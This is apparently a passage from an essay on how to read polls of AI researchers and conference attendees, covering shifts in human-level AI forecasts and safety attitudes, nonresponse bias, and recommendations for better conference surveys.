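The best-supported change among researchers is in the HLMI forecast, which moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, the typical forecast moved about 12 years earlier, and chance could plausibly have shifted that estimate by about five years either way. The four venues added in 2023 made almost no difference. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so even going from a sample with none of them to one made up entirely of them would not explain the whole 13 years. Many researchers must have changed their forecasts.

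The further move to 2042 in the 2024 survey is less certain, because it was smaller and the response rate had fallen, so a different mix of respondents could account for some of it. The jump in the median extinction estimate is not reliable evidence that opinion changed, because most of the underlying answers barely moved and a slight change in who answered could have produced the rest of the jump.

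Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority has risen by about 20 points since 2016. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016, but the rise is still too large to be due to chance and probably reflects a real change in the field. However, the median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years in their area of AI, so around half of the respondents had not yet started in that area in 2016. The survey can't show how much of the rise came from people changing their minds and how much from newcomers.

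Comparing different conferences is riskier still. In the 2011 poll, the median participant gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. The corresponding date in the Expert Survey was 2061 when researchers were asked in 2016, and 2047 in 2023. The 2011 poll probably gave an earlier date than the 2016 survey because people who went to a conference on machine intelligence already expected human-level AI sooner than the average machine-learning researcher did, not because researchers lost confidence over those five years and later regained it.

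The shift at the Harvard talk shows that people changed their views, because the researchers matched each person's answers. Game developers' increasingly negative view of generative AI very probably reflects a real change too. A different crowd could have produced the changes in Cerebral Valley's bubble poll and leogao's acronym test, and perhaps some of the darker mood that Pariser noticed at The Curve. The jump in public concern that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023 is the strongest evidence of changed opinion among these cases, because Pew weights its sample to match the adult population, which changes little in a year.

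### How to run a better conference poll

The simplest improvement would be to invite fewer people and try harder to reach them. If an organiser picked 1,000 names at random from the registration list and persuaded 600 to answer, the margin of error would be about 4 points. If the correlation between responding and opinion were 0.05 among the people invited, the error from nonresponse would be about 2 points, compared with 6 for a survey with a 15% response rate. The worst-case range for a result of 58% would also narrow, from 9–94% to 35–75%.

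Getting 60% of people to answer would be difficult by email, as the Expert Survey's experience with payments suggests. It would be easier at a conference, where everyone has to collect a badge. The registration system could select every 25th person, and staff could ask those people to answer three questions on a tablet before they go in. At a meeting the size of NeurIPS in San Diego, this would produce almost 1,000 invitations. It would also reach people before any speaker could influence them.

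Organisers could test for bias by asking a question to which they already know the answer, such as whether people attended the previous year, and comparing the responses with their own records. If 50% of respondents say yes but the true figure is 30%, regulars are overrepresented. The answers about AI might then be biased too, and the organisers could weight the results to correct the imbalance.

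A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, is the best way to detect whether people change their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, announced in *Introducing LEAP*, does this with forecasts about AI. But people drop out of panels, those who stay may think more about AI because of the repeated questions, and the original members gradually stop resembling a fast-growing field. Adding some new people to each wave would help with the last problem, and comparing them with the existing members would show whether repeated questioning had changed anyone's answers.

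Better reporting would take almost no effort. *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements* requires researchers to publish the dates of a survey and the number of answers from each frame or list. Conference pollsters should also publish how many people they invited, the exact wording of the questions and the share of respondents in each kind of job.
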